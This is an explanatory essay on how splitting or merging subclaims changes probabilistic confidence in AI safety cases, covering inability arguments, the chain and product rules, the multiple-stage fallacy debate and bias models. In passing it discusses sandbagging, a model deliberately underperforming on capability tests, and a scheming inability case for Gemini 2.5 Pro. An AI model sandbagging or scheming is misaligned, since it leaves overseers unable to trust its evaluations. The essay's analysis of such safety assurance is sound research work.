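# How splitting or merging subclaims changes confidence in AI safety claims

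## Inability arguments and how their subclaims are combined

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Writers of AI safety cases usually divide a broad claim, such as "this model cannot give attackers serious help", into narrower claims that test results or expert opinion can support. An assessor may then assign a probability to each narrower claim and multiply the probabilities. The product tends to fall as the number of claims grows, and people who work on AI risk disagree about whether this makes the assessor's judgement more or less accurate.

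*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) reports that Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted the safety case in 1965 and that the method has since spread to cars, health care and high-rise buildings. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) explains why industries wanted it. Regulators used to check that developers had followed set design rules. After a series of accidents between the 1960s and the 1980s, critics objected that following rules gave developers little reason to examine the safety of the whole system. With a safety case, reviewers assume that the system is unsafe until the developer presents a convincing argument that it is safe.

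Buhl and colleagues divide a safety case into four parts: an objective (for instance, a maximum yearly chance of a disaster), an argument that the system meets it, the evidence for the argument, and a scope, meaning the conditions of use for which the argument holds. Typically the developer writes the case, an independent party reviews it, and a board of directors or a regulator uses it to decide whether to release the system.

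AI developers have borrowed the method selectively. Feakins and colleagues complain that safety cases for AI mostly argue from tests at the point of release, whereas older industries build the case from the first design onwards. They write that aircraft engines are safe to use because of engineering decisions made throughout development, not merely because the test flights succeeded. If nearly all the support for a claim comes from tests, the argument must include a separate claim about each thing that could make a test misleading.

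An inability argument is meant to show that an AI system lacks the capability to cause a given harm, even with every safeguard removed. It relies on tests more heavily than any other kind of safety argument. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024) list three alternatives: that safeguards contain a capable system (control), that a capable system reliably behaves well (trustworthiness), and that credible AI advisers vouch for it (deference). They expected developers to start with inability arguments and move on to the others as systems grew more powerful. Balesni, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2024) reported in *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* that in late 2024 developers were still relying mainly on inability arguments to claim that their models could not cause a catastrophe.

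Nobody can directly test whether a model would help bring down a power grid. Clymer and colleagues describe the usual alternative. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, works out strategies the model or its users could use to cause the harm. The team then designs proxy tasks, which are safe, gradable exercises chosen so that a model that fails them could not carry out those strategies. Testers try hard to get the model to succeed, including by training it further on the tasks. If it still fails, the developer infers that it cannot carry out the strategies either.

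### Why a decision-maker may want a number

The top-level claim of a safety case is usually stated without a level of confidence, as in "deploying the system does not pose unacceptable cyber risk". Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) present a detailed inability argument for cyberattacks in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, and concede that all their claims are stated this way. They expect real developers to believe such claims to varying degrees, and suggest assigning a probability to each claim and carrying the probabilities up to the top-level claim.

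A board that reads "no unacceptable risk" in a safety case will want to know how sure its writers are. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) gives several uses for a numerical measure of confidence. It can help a developer judge when it has done enough safety work, compare different ways of arguing, and explain the risk of deployment to the people who must accept it. Decisions also require more confidence when more harm is at stake, and without some measure nobody can say whether a safety case provides enough.

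In 2025 Google DeepMind published an inability argument for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro about scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Six outside reviewers spent about a day a week on it for three months. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) reports that DeepMind had listed weaknesses in its argument but had not quantified the resulting risks, explained why those risks were acceptable, or analysed how much confidence the claims needed. The reviewers recommend asking a developer for its confidence in the top claim, or at least for its view of which parts are weakest.

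A safety claim can state a risk as a probability, and an assessor's confidence in that claim is a separate probability. Buhl and colleagues give a sample objective under which a system is too dangerous if its chance of causing an event with a thousand or more deaths is one in ten million per year or higher. An assessor could be 70% confident that a system's risk is below that threshold, where the 70% measures how far the assessor trusts the argument about the system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues compare this confidence to a weather forecaster's track record, which is separate from the forecast. The probabilities multiplied below are all confidences of this kind.

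Many safety engineers distrust such figures. Barrett, Fox and colleagues cite interviews with 19 practitioners, of whom 13 viewed quantitative methods negatively and one positively. A common worry was that nobody can reliably reduce qualitative evidence to a single value. Bloomfield and Rushby, who developed one of the leading methods for writing and checking safety cases, think the absolute values mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments about the same system (*Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, 2024). However, a decision-maker with a release threshold needs the absolute value.

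### A small argument with four subclaims

Take the claim that a certain model cannot give attackers serious help. A developer might support it with four others:

- **A (coverage):** the tests cover the tasks that matter to an attacker.
- **B (elicitation):** the testers drew out the model's full ability, using good prompts, software tools and further training.
- **C (no sandbagging):** the model did not hold back, that is, deliberately perform below its ability.
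- **D (low scores):** the scores fall below the level at which the model would be dangerous.

A to D are subclaims, and the claim they support is their parent claim. Each subclaim can fail separately. A test suite may omit the one skill that attackers lack, or testers may give up on a task the model could have done with a better prompt. Reviewers of the Gemini argument objected that Google DeepMind had offered no proof that the model was not sandbagging. D is open to doubt even when the scores are clear, because someone may have graded the answers wrongly or set the danger level too high.

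Even if all four subclaims are true, the parent claim follows only if nothing else could make it false. Clymer and colleagues include in their standard inability argument a premise that the system will stay incapable while people modify it after release, but A to D do not cover this. Gaps like this one can be addressed with a side-claim, which is a stated condition that must hold for a step of the argument to be sound. Here it might read "if A to D are true, no other way remains for this model to give attackers serious help". Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a side-claim works in logic just like another subclaim, but they keep it separate so that reviewers carefully check whether the subclaims are enough to establish the parent claim.

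Confidence is an assessor's subjective probability that a claim is true, and doubt is one minus confidence. An assessor who is 90% confident in the tests' coverage has 10% doubt about it.

The choice of four subclaims is partly a matter of taste. Goemans and colleagues treat weak testing and sandbagging as two forms of one problem, the failure to draw out what a model can do, so a developer could reasonably merge B and C into "the scores reflect the model's real ability". Another developer might split A into one subclaim for each type of attack. Splitting replaces a subclaim with several that are together equivalent to it, and merging does the reverse. An argument's granularity is how finely its author has divided the claim.

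### Two ways of multiplying

An assessor can give either a marginal or a conditional estimate for a subclaim such as elicitation. A marginal estimate answers "How likely is it that the testers drew out the model's full ability?" without assuming any of the other subclaims. A conditional estimate assumes that the earlier subclaims are true, and answers "If the tests cover the relevant tasks, how likely is it that the testers drew out the full ability?" The two estimates may well differ. A team careful enough to pick the right tasks is probably careful in its prompting too, so evidence for one subclaim is also evidence for the other.

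The chain rule uses conditional estimates. In words, the probability that several claims are all true equals the probability of the first, times the probability of the second given the first, times the probability of the third given the first two, and so on to the end. In symbols, with the upright bar read as "given":

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B) × P(D | A and B and C)

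This is a theorem of probability. It holds for any claims whatever, in any order, however closely they hang together.

The product rule uses marginal estimates:

P(A and B and C and D) = P(A) × P(B) × P(C) × P(D)

It gives the right answer when the subclaims are independent, meaning that learning whether some are true would not change the probability of the others. Otherwise it is usually wrong.

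Suppose an argument has two subclaims, coverage and elicitation, and an assessor is 90% confident in coverage. The assessor would be 95% confident in elicitation if the tests cover the right tasks, but only 45% confident if they don't, because the team would look careless. Weighting these two figures by the probability of each case gives a marginal confidence in elicitation of 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 90%. The chain rule then gives 0.9 × 0.95 ≈ 86% for both subclaims together, while the product rule gives 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%, which is too low in this case.

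Multiplying the subclaims' marginal probabilities can also give too high a result. Before anyone has run the tests, thorough elicitation makes low scores less likely, since a model will score better when testers try hard to draw out its abilities. The probability of low scores given thorough elicitation should therefore be lower than the marginal probability of low scores.

Barrett, Fox and colleagues derive the product rule by explicitly assuming independence, but question that assumption because teams responsible for different safeguards may share a budget, staff and research findings. Bloomfield and Rushby reach the same rule by a different argument. They reason that all the claims in a sound argument must be true, so an assessor judges each subclaim in a context where the others hold. On this view, an estimate that looks marginal is "really" conditional. They acknowledged that some readers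 would find this too aggressive, and in August 2025 they stopped recommending the product calculation for general use. *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025) sets out the method they recommended instead, which treats subclaims differently according to how much they depend on one another.

### The gap between the parts and the whole

Now let the assessor give each of the four subclaims 90%, as marginal estimates, and take the side-claim as certain. Assume too that the parent claim is true only if all four subclaims are. Barrett, Fox and colleagues make the same assumption in their formulas, and it is a real simplification, because a model may be harmless even though the tests of it were poor. The product rule gives

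0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.656

or about 66%. A doubt of 10% about each part has become a doubt of 34% about the whole. Had the side-claim also received 90%, the result would have been 59%.

But the same assessor might have said 85% if asked directly, based on the same test report, how likely it was that the model cannot give attackers serious help. If a board requires 80% before release, the model would pass on the direct estimate and fail on the multiplied one. To get 85% by multiplying, the assessor would have had to put about 96% on every subclaim, and few people can reliably tell whether their confidence in a set of tests is 90% or 96%. Dependence of the kind in the two-step example explains only a little of the gap. Changing elicitation from 90% to 95%, with the other figures unchanged, raises the product to 69%.

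One possibility is that 85% was a fair judgement of the evidence and multiplying the subclaims' probabilities lowered it for no good reason. The AI-safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named this error the multiple-stage fallacy. The other possibility is that splitting the claim exposed overconfidence, because the assessor had said 85% without thinking about each way the claim could fail, and 66% is closer to what the evidence supports.

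## The charge that multiplying many stages misleads, and the replies

Yudkowsky described the multiple-stage fallacy in a March 2016 Facebook post that also appeared on the Effective Altruism Forum. By his definition, someone commits it by listing several stages on the way to an outcome, giving each a probability, and multiplying them to get a small number. He had previously called it the "Conjunction Fallacy Fallacy". The conjunction fallacy is the mistake of thinking two things are more likely to happen together than one of them is to happen at all. Yudkowsky complained that people invoke it to make almost any event look improbable.

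His main objection is that people multiply marginal estimates where the chain rule needs conditional ones. A forecaster judging the fifth stage should imagine that the first four have already happened, but will often picture the world as it is today. He added that knowing the rule may not help much, because people revise their beliefs less when they imagine a surprising success than when they see one.

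He also objected that people overlook ways an outcome can come about without one of the listed stages, so the product leaves them out. The four-subclaim argument has the same gap, since a badly tested model may still be harmless.

The rest of the charge is that people tend to pick probabilities towards the middle of the scale, so a long enough list of stages brings the product close to zero for almost any claim, even when the list's writer lets the audience supply the figures. A motivated sceptic will be tempted to add stages. In a safety case, a hostile reviewer gains from having many subclaims, while a developer who wants to release a model gains from having few. Yudkowsky thought that people who had read about overconfidence were especially at risk of being misled, because they had learned to distrust any estimate as high as 90%.

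### Silver's six stages

Yudkowsky's main example came from Nate Silver, the statistician who ran the forecasting site FiveThirtyEight. In August 2015 Silver published "Trump's Six Stages of Doom", which gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. *Multiple stage fallacy*, a later account on Arbital, a reference site Yudkowsky contributed to, lists the stages: "Free-for-all", "Heightened scrutiny", "Iowa and New Hampshire", "Winnowing", "Delegate accumulation" and "Endgame". Silver gave Trump at best a 50% chance of passing each one. Multiplying six 50% chances gives 1 in 64, or about 1.6%.

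By March 2016 Trump had passed the first four stages, and Silver's figures for the remaining two implied a 25% chance of winning the nomination. Prediction markets, where people bet on events and the prices serve as probabilities, put it at 74%. Yudkowsky suggested that the market's figure must combine something like a 90% chance of collecting enough delegates and an 80% chance of then winning the convention. He wrote that those two estimates would have sounded overconfident without a market to back them up.

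Trump's eventual nomination is weak evidence against the 2% estimate, because events with a 2% chance do sometimes happen. Yudkowsky himself conceded that a low starting probability "might not have been crazy". The market price is better evidence because it bears on a narrower estimate, the chance of passing the last two stages given the first four.

If Silver should have given those two stages 74% together, leaving the first four at 50% each would have raised his total from 1.6% to 4.6%, which is still very low. He could also have kept his original total by giving the first four stages about 38% each. The 74% figure is therefore much stronger evidence against the way Silver divided his doubt among the stages than against his total.

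The March 2016 price of 74% is also an imperfect measure of what Silver should have said about the last two stages. In August 2015 he had to average over every way Trump might get through the first four, including narrow escapes that left a strong rival in the race. Traders in March 2016 knew which of these had happened. The correct conditional estimate in August was the average of the prices that traders would have set in each case, and 74% is only one of those prices. Silver's 25% still looks too low, since a candidate who has survived months of scrutiny and several rounds of voting is probably a strong one, but we can't tell from a single price how much too low it was.

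Yudkowsky's post had said that neglected alternatives played no critical part in Silver's error, but Arbital points out that Trump won enough delegates in the fifth stage to avoid a convention fight in the sixth. The 50% factor for the sixth stage was wrong in that situation, because a candidate who arrives with a clear majority of delegates is nearly certain to win. A forecaster could describe the error as overlooking a route around the sixth stage or as failing to condition on the fifth.

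Multiplication may not have been the main cause of Silver's mistake. Fortune (2016) reported that he was still giving Trump only 12 or 13% in early January 2016, when Trump had been a candidate for half a year. *Nate Silver mostly puts his finger on what happened* (Wang, 2016), a rival forecaster's discussion of the post-mortem Silver wrote after the nomination, reports that Silver now thought he should have started at 10 to 12%. With 74% for the last two stages together, a total of 11% requires about 15% for the first four together, or 62% each. By Silver's later estimate, then, he had underrated Trump at the early stages too, where there was little earlier success to condition on.

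Wang argued that the polls had long pointed to Trump and that Silver had gone beyond them, or in Silver's words "acted like a pundit". In *Did data journalism lose*, Wang called the six-stage theory a wrong path and judged Trump's nomination nearly inevitable by early February. A forecaster who discounts the polls will probably underrate the leading candidate whether or not he divides the race into stages.

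### Kaufman's list of ways cryonics could fail

Yudkowsky's other example was a blog post about cryonics, which means freezing people after death in the hope of reviving them later. The programmer Jeff Kaufman was deciding whether to sign up. People he asked had put the chance of revival anywhere from one in two to less than one in a million, without giving reasons. In *Breaking Down Cryonics Probabilities*, Kaufman (2011) therefore listed everything he thought could go wrong, from botched paperwork to a future society with no interest in running a simulation of him. Yudkowsky called the result an "absolutely ridiculous and egregious example" of the fallacy.

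A version that Kaufman posted on the discussion site LessWrong, *How Likely Is Cryonics To Work?* (2011), gives his 31 estimates. They fall into four groups, each with an entry for "other" problems that he had not thought of:

| Part of the process | Number of entries | Chance given to "other" | Chance of failure in this part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Getting frozen | 13 | 35% | 86% |
| Staying frozen | 7 | 30% | 80% |
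| Being revived | 10 | 40% | 93% |
| Anything else | 1 | 5% | 5% |

Kaufman turned each chance of failure into a chance of success, multiplied, and arrived at a 1 in 567 chance of revival.

Kaufman (2016) replied to Yudkowsky within days, in *Multiple Stage Fallacy?*, that he had not multiplied marginal estimates. A footnote to his original post explained that each figure assumed none of the earlier problems had occurred. For example, his figure for the chance that his cryonics company would go out of business assumed that society had not collapsed. Yudkowsky had therefore misdescribed the estimate on this first point.

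Kaufman did accept that it is hard to imagine a string of successes and fully take in what they would imply, which he called "a real downside" of the approach. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum showed how this might have affected his figures. Kaufman's estimates put the chance of getting frozen and staying frozen at about 3%. If that happened, there would probably be a reason, such as cryonics having become popular and well funded, that would also improve the odds of revival.

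On alternative routes, Kaufman replied that he could see only one likely path, in which someone scans the frozen brain and runs it as a simulation. He put the obvious alternative, reviving the body itself, at under 0.1% "all on its own", because the chemicals that protect frozen tissue are toxic. But by then his estimate for the main path was only 1 in 1,500, or 0.07%. If he meant 0.1% as the total for bodily revival, including it could have more than doubled his answer. The dismissal works only if he meant 0.1% for that single step, which would still have to be multiplied by the chances of getting and staying frozen.

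The complaint about middling probabilities applies only partly to Kaufman's figures. He gave 16 of his 27 named problems a chance of 10% or less, so he was willing to be confident about particular steps. But when a LessWrong commenter merged the 31 entries into eight categories, which left the total unchanged, the four "other" entries turned out to have a combined chance of 74%. Kaufman later agreed that this had been a mistake. Correcting it would not have changed the outcome, because he had worked out that he would sign up at odds of 1 in 33 or better, and his figures still give only about 1 in 147 with all four "other" entries removed.

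He also used that threshold to answer the suggestion that he was a motivated sceptic. He had set it before he built the model, he wanted cryonics to work, and he would have signed up if the number had been higher. Setting a threshold in advance keeps a person from moving it to suit the answer, but an unconscious preference could still shape the list of stages.

### What happened when Kaufman shortened the list

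In *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, Kaufman (2012) removed some steps that he thought very likely to succeed, such as getting the paperwork right, and cut back the allowance for "other", leaving 24 entries. His estimate fell from 1 in 567 to 1 in 1,500. If splitting had made his earlier estimate so low, the shorter list should have raised it.

The cause was a single entry, the chance that current methods preserve too little, which Kaufman raised from 50% to 95% after reading a neuroscientist's argument that freezing irretrievably destroys the connections between brain cells. That change alone divides the chance of success by ten. In his 2011 figures, deleting only the four named, near-certain steps that he dropped moves the total from 1 in 567 to about 1 in 480. Deleting three of the four vague catch-all "other" entries as well brings it to about 1 in 131. The tenfold cut then gives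 roughly 1 in 1,300, close to the total he reported. The evidence about brain tissue therefore changed the total more than both deletions did.

Kaufman also took five other people through the 24 questions, and each settled on an answer before anyone shared theirs. Their estimates of the chance of failure ranged from 35% to 98%, while his own was more than 99.9%. Kelly, the most optimistic, gave a 65% chance of success, which requires an average probability of about 98% per step. Yudkowsky had written that a long enough list can drive the apparent probability of anything down to zero, even if the audience supplies the numbers. Kelly's answers show that 24 steps need not do this when someone is willing to give probabilities near 100%.

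Two estimates by another participant, Jim, allow a rough comparison between a short list and a long one. He appears to be the commenter who had merged Kaufman's entries into eight categories fifteen months earlier and, using his own figures for the eight, reached a 71% chance of failure. On the 24-step list he reached 80%. His chance of success fell from 29% to 20% as the list tripled in length, which is the direction Yudkowsky would predict, but Jim may have changed his mind between the two estimates.

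When Kaufman posted these results on LessWrong in *More Cryonics Probability Estimates*, a commenter whom he later identified as Yudkowsky called the model a "bias-manipulating 'unpacking' trick". Unpacking means describing an event by listing its parts or the ways it could happen. Yudkowsky objected that the list unpacked only the failures. He said he could make success look almost certain by lumping the failures into one or two categories and dividing the paths to success ever more finely. Another commenter replied that unpacking counters the planning fallacy, the habit of underestimating how much trouble a plan will run into, and that it would be better to unpack both sides than neither. Unpacking both sides would have been a fairer test of Kaufman's estimate. He had only partly done this, since he considered other paths to revival but judged them too unlikely to include.

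### An invalid method or a badly used one

The word "fallacy" suggests that multiplying the probabilities of stages is itself a mistake. One commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum complained that the name blurs two claims: that analysing an event in stages is a mistake, and that people who do so often make the particular mistakes Yudkowsky lists.

The first claim is false as stated, because the chain rule is a theorem. A commenter on LessWrong coined "multiple stage fallacy fallacy" for the belief that the equation is false, and complained that readers had adopted Yudkowsky's label without his reasons. The commenter thought the real errors were treating optional stages as required and failing to condition properly on earlier stages. Someone who avoids both errors can use as many stages as they like. People on LessWrong have since applied Yudkowsky's label to other estimates, including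 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith's estimate of the risk from power-seeking AI, which he reached by multiplying probabilities.

Yudkowsky did not deny the theorem, and his first objection depends on it. But he went beyond warning about misuse, writing that he had never reasoned this way and did not recommend it. Arbital quotes him as calling the method "a doomed methodology" because even Silver could not get away with it. His claim is the practical one that the errors are so hard to avoid that people do better without the method. To support it, he would need to show that undivided estimates are more accurate than multiplied ones. He does not say in his post what an undivided estimate of Trump's chances would have been in August 2015, and he accepted that the result surprised many people.

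Yudkowsky had offered two examples, and Kaufman wanted to see many more, both successes and failures, before anyone called the approach a fallacy. The two examples are weak evidence because Silver's is a single forecast that Yudkowsky picked out when it was already going wrong, and Kaufman's is an estimate that nobody can yet check against an outcome.

The defenders' evidence is also weak. Kaufman's example of success was the conversion funnel, in which a business estimates what share of people will complete each step towards a purchase and multiplies the shares. He said that this works far better than guessing the overall rate, but gave no figures. The example also avoids the hardest part of forecasting a single event, which is having to imagine the conditional probabilities. A business can often observe them by counting how many of the customers who reached one step went on to the next.

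Another defence came from someone who had taken part in the Good Judgment Project, a research programme that ran large forecasting tournaments. In a comment that a reader copied to the Effective Altruism Forum without naming the commenter, this person recalled that the kind of calculation Yudkowsky was attacking was one the top forecasters "would use all the time", and that nobody had thought it inaccurate. This counts against the view that the method is doomed, but it is one recollection, and good forecasters may succeed for other reasons. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists fifteen things associated with successful forecasting, in rough order of importance and confidence. "Fermi-izing", or breaking a question into parts that are easier to estimate, comes thirteenth. The term also covers estimates of quantities, so its inclusion supports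 multiplying probabilities only indirectly.

Perhaps the most serious objection to Yudkowsky's advice is that it guards against the rarer mistake. A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum saw no particular evidence that the multiple-stage fallacy is common, and worried much more about people becoming overconfident because of flimsy, oversimplified models. People who stop dividing claims into parts lose a way of noticing what such a model leaves out. One reply cited Yudkowsky's reading of the psychological literature, that people warned about overconfidence are as likely to overcorrect as to undercorrect, but it named no studies.

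Another reply was that multiplying stages itself produces overconfidence, because it leads people to give events extremely low probabilities. Both sides have a point, since estimates can be too cautious about each part and too confident about the whole. Silver gave each stage a noncommittal 50%, but multiplying the stages produced a strong claim, a 2% chance of the nomination.

For a safety claim, which of these mistakes is the bigger danger depends on the number of subclaims. The assessor who said 85% when asked directly and got 66% from four subclaims moved towards the middle of the scale and became more cautious about releasing the model. Twenty subclaims at 90% each would give 12%, which is a confident judgement that the argument fails somewhere, even though the assessor thinks each part is probably sound.

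## What splitting a claim does to its probability

The chain rule implies that splitting a claim should leave its probability unchanged, provided that the assessor meets a few conditions. Take a claim W and divide it into parts X, Y and Z, so that W is true exactly when all three parts are. A conditional probability is by definition a ratio: P(Y | X) equals P(X and Y) divided by P(X). With each conditional factor written as a ratio, the chain rule's product becomes

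P(X) × [P(X and Y) / P(X)] × [P(X and Y and Z) / P(X and Y)]

Each denominator cancels the numerator before it, which leaves P(X and Y and Z). This is the probability of W, because W is true exactly when X, Y and Z are all true. This works for any number of parts, as long as no denominator is zero. An assessor who splits one subclaim of a larger argument therefore replaces one factor with several that multiply to the same number.

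The proof assumes that the parts together are equivalent to the whole claim, that each estimate is conditional on the earlier parts being true, and that the assessor is coherent, meaning that their probabilities together obey the rules of probability. If a coherent assessor is 90% sure of a claim, their estimates will average about 96.5% per step when the claim is split into three steps, and about 99% when it is split into ten.

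If splitting a claim changes its estimated probability, then the estimates are biased or inconsistent, the assessor has multiplied marginal estimates of dependent subclaims, or the subclaims together are not equivalent to the original claim. The proof does not show whether the assessor's 85% or 66% is the better estimate.

### The limits on a joint probability

Marginal estimates alone do not determine how likely several subclaims are to be true together, but they do set limits. The upper limit is the smallest of the confidences, since the subclaims cannot all be true more often than the least likely one is. For the lower limit, consider how the set can fail. The probability that at least one subclaim is false cannot exceed the sum of the separate doubts, because adding the doubts counts any overlap more than once. Therefore

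1 − (sum of the doubts) ≤ P(all true) ≤ smallest confidence

with zero in place of the left-hand side if it is negative. These are the Fréchet bounds, and safety engineers call the lower one the sum of doubts.

If four subclaims each have a probability of 90%, the probability that all four are true is between 60% and 90%. It is 60% if at most one subclaim is ever false, and 90% if the four are always false together. The assessor's direct answer of 85% is therefore consistent with the four estimates. But the subclaims' separate chances of being false add up to 40%, while the chance that at least one is false is only 15%. This means that when any subclaim is false, an average of 2.7 of the four must be false. If the subclaims were independent, the average would be about 1.2.

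The product of 66% is much closer to the lower limit than to the upper one, so it can be too high by at most 6 points but too low by as many as 24. With ten subclaims at 99%, the limits are 90% and 99%, and the product is 90.4%. So when an assessor is nearly sure of every subclaim, assuming independence gives a probability close to the lowest possible.

The lower limit applies to every valid argument. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) credits the philosophers Suppes and Adams with the theorem that doubt about a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the doubts about its premises. If every premise is needed and the premises are consistent, some assignment of probabilities reaches that maximum. The maximum doubt grows with the number of premises. Three premises with a doubt of 1/11 each allow a doubt of up to 3/11 about the conclusion, and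 a fourth such premise raises this to 4/11.

The sum of doubts quickly becomes useless as the number of subclaims grows. It gives zero confidence in the main claim whenever average confidence in the n subclaims is at or below 1 − 1/n, as with twenty subclaims at 95%. An example from Barrett, Fox and colleagues has this problem with only three subclaims. Their claim that a developer would take a dangerous AI system offline within a week depended on detecting new attacks (48%), revising the safety case in time (81%) and then removing the system (56%). The doubts add up to more than one, so this method gives zero confidence, while the product gives 22%. Bloomfield and Rushby later pointed out that the subclaims about detection and removal were already worded conditionally, and concluded that the product was exact in this case.

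Splitting also moves the limits. Suppose the assessor merges elicitation and no sandbagging into one subclaim and gives it 86%. The limits for the argument are then 66% and 86%, compared with 60% and 90% when the four subclaims are separate. For a coherent assessor, splitting cannot narrow the limits, because separate estimates of the parts leave out how much the doubts about them overlap.

### Positive and negative dependence

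The product rule uses P(B) where the chain rule uses P(B | A), so its result is too low when the truth of A makes B more likely (positive dependence) and too high when it makes B less likely (negative dependence). With more subclaims, the product rule makes the same substitution for each one after the first, using its probability alone instead of its probability given that all the earlier ones are true.

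Positive dependence can be very strong among AI systems. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj, 2026) reports 18,000 trials in which one AI agent handed work to another. When both agents used the same model, both failed in 90% of the trials in which at least one did. If each agent failed 10% of the time with that much overlap, both would succeed in about 89% of trials, compared with the 81% predicted by the product rule. Using a different model for the second agent reduced the overlap, but whether that model came from the same company or another made no significant difference. A developer who uses one model both to write tests and to grade the answers may face a similar problem, since one blind spot could undermine two subclaims.

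Knowing how likely each pair of subclaims is to be true together does not settle how likely all of them are to be true together. In an example from Bhardwaj and colleagues, three components each succeed 60% of the time, and any two succeed together 46.5% of the time. All three might then succeed together anywhere from 33% to 46.5% of the time. Multiplying the three individual probabilities gives 22%, which is below that range.

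Knowing more about how the parts behave together narrows the range of possible probabilities for the whole. For a real four-stage system, the success rates of single stages and pairs showed only that the whole system succeeded at least 25% of the time. Adding the rates for every set of three stages raised this lower bound to 41%. Someone assessing a safety case usually has one model and one set of tests, not thousands of trials, and so must estimate the overlap between subclaims by judgement.

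### Estimates with a constant bias

Even conditional estimates may be biased. A convenient way to model this uses odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so that 90% becomes odds of 9. The log-odds is the logarithm of this number. It is zero at 50%, positive above and negative below. The model multiplies the log-odds of each true probability by a constant k, which is the same as raising the odds to the power k:

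estimated odds = (true odds)^k

Here a "true" probability is the one the evidence supports. A constant below 1 pulls estimates towards 50%, and a constant above 1 pushes them towards 0% or 100%. According to *Automatic and Fast Encoding of Representational Uncertainty*, people typically overestimate small probabilities and underestimate large ones, which is consistent with a constant below 1.

The table shows the probability an assessor arrives at for a claim with a true probability of 90% after splitting it into equal steps, estimating each step with the same bias and multiplying the estimates.

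| Constant | 1 step | 3 steps | 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.58 | 78% | 66% | 50% |
| 0.8 | 85% | 82% | 77% |
| 1 (no bias) | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 1.25 | 94% | 95% | 97% |

Splitting lowers the result for an assessor who is too cautious about each step and raises it for one who is too confident, moving it further from 90% in both cases. If the bias is constant, splitting therefore makes overconfidence worse. Its defenders say that it exposes overconfidence, which can be true only if splitting changes how people judge the evidence, for instance by drawing their attention to ways of failing that they had overlooked.

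The drift is slow when the bias is mild. If n steps share a small total doubt equally, the estimated total doubt is roughly proportional to n^(1 − k). With k = 0.8, doubling the number of steps adds about 15% to the estimated doubt, and splitting the 90% claim into a hundred steps would only lower its estimated probability to 66%. *The confidence-noise confidence-boost (CNCB) model of confidence rating data* uses a more general formula, in which estimates may be biased toward a value other than 50%. This changes the figures, but the trend over many steps is the same.

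The constant of 0.58 is derived from *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which reports that language models hedge their forecasts, often giving something like 60% to an event whose true probability is 85%. To correct for this, the paper multiplied the log-odds by the square root of 3, about 1.73, which made the forecasts more accurate. If that multiplier exactly undid the bias, the bias had multiplied the log-odds by 1/1.73, or 0.58.

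This is only a rough guide to the bias in a single judgement. Alur and colleagues took the multiplier from earlier work on combining forecasts and applied it to averages of several forecasts. Forecasts by superforecasters, people with unusually good records, also scored best with a multiplier of 1.72. Still, if a language model hedges this much, its estimate could fall from 78% to 50% merely because someone asked it ten questions instead of one.

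### Ceilings and random error

A ceiling has a much larger effect. If an assessor refuses to go above 80% for any step, ten steps give at most 0.8^10, or 11%, and twenty give at most about 1%. Once a step reaches the ceiling, stronger evidence doesn't raise the assessor's estimate. Yudkowsky's warning that a long enough list can drive any probability towards zero fits a ceiling much better than a mild bias.

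Random error can produce a ceiling by itself. Costello and Watts (2012), in *Surprisingly Rational*, model a person who judges how likely an event is by counting remembered cases, and who misreads each case with a small probability d. If the true probability is P, the average estimate is

P + d − 2dP

The misreadings are random, but when P is above 50% there are more true cases to miss than false ones to count by mistake, so the average estimate is too low. With d at 5%, the average estimate never exceeds 95%. A 90% claim would get 86% if judged whole, but 78% if split into three steps and 54% if split into ten, assuming errors on different steps are independent. Costello and Watts did not intend their model for conditional probabilities, so applying it to the steps of an argument is an extrapolation.

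If the errors in the subclaim estimates are independent and average zero, splitting adds no bias, because the average of a product of independent estimates is the product of their averages. Splitting does change the spread of the estimate. *The Reliability of Subjective Probabilities Obtained Through Decomposition* derives a formula for the random error of a split estimate from the properties of its parts and compares it with the error of a direct estimate.

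For equal steps with small errors, the typical error of the product grows roughly with the square root of the number of steps. If a 90% claim is split into three steps, each typically off by 2 points, the product would typically be off by about 3 points. Splitting would then improve on a direct estimate that is typically off by 5 points, but not on one that is typically off by 2. Errors with a common source, such as general optimism about the testing team, do not cancel. Errors near 100% can also hardly average out to zero, because when the true probability is 99%, an estimate can be at most 1 point too high.

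### Parts that say more than the whole

So far the parent claim has been true only if all its subclaims were. In many safety arguments the subclaims are sufficient for the parent claim but not necessary, as with a badly tested model that is harmless anyway. The probability of the parent claim then has two components:

P(parent) = P(all true) + P(not all true) × P(parent | not all true)

The second component cannot be negative, so the probability that all the subclaims are true is a lower bound on the probability of the parent claim. That is why Bloomfield and Rushby wrote their old product formula with "at least" rather than "equals".

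This could account for the whole gap between 66% and 85%. If the assessor thinks the model has a 56% chance of being harmless even when one or more subclaims are false, the formula gives 66% + 34% × 56%, or 85%. Both figures could be correct, because 66% is the chance that the whole argument is sound, while 85% is the chance that the model cannot give attackers serious help. A board that wants to know whether the model is dangerous needs the 85% figure, although it may reasonably hesitate to rely on safety that the developer's argument does not explain.

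Splitting often introduces such surplus requirements. A developer might divide "the testers drew out the model's full ability" into subclaims about good prompts, good software tools and thorough further training. But thorough training may bring out the full ability even with mediocre prompts. The three subclaims together therefore require more than the original claim, and the probability that all three are true can be lower than the original's without any new reason to doubt the original.

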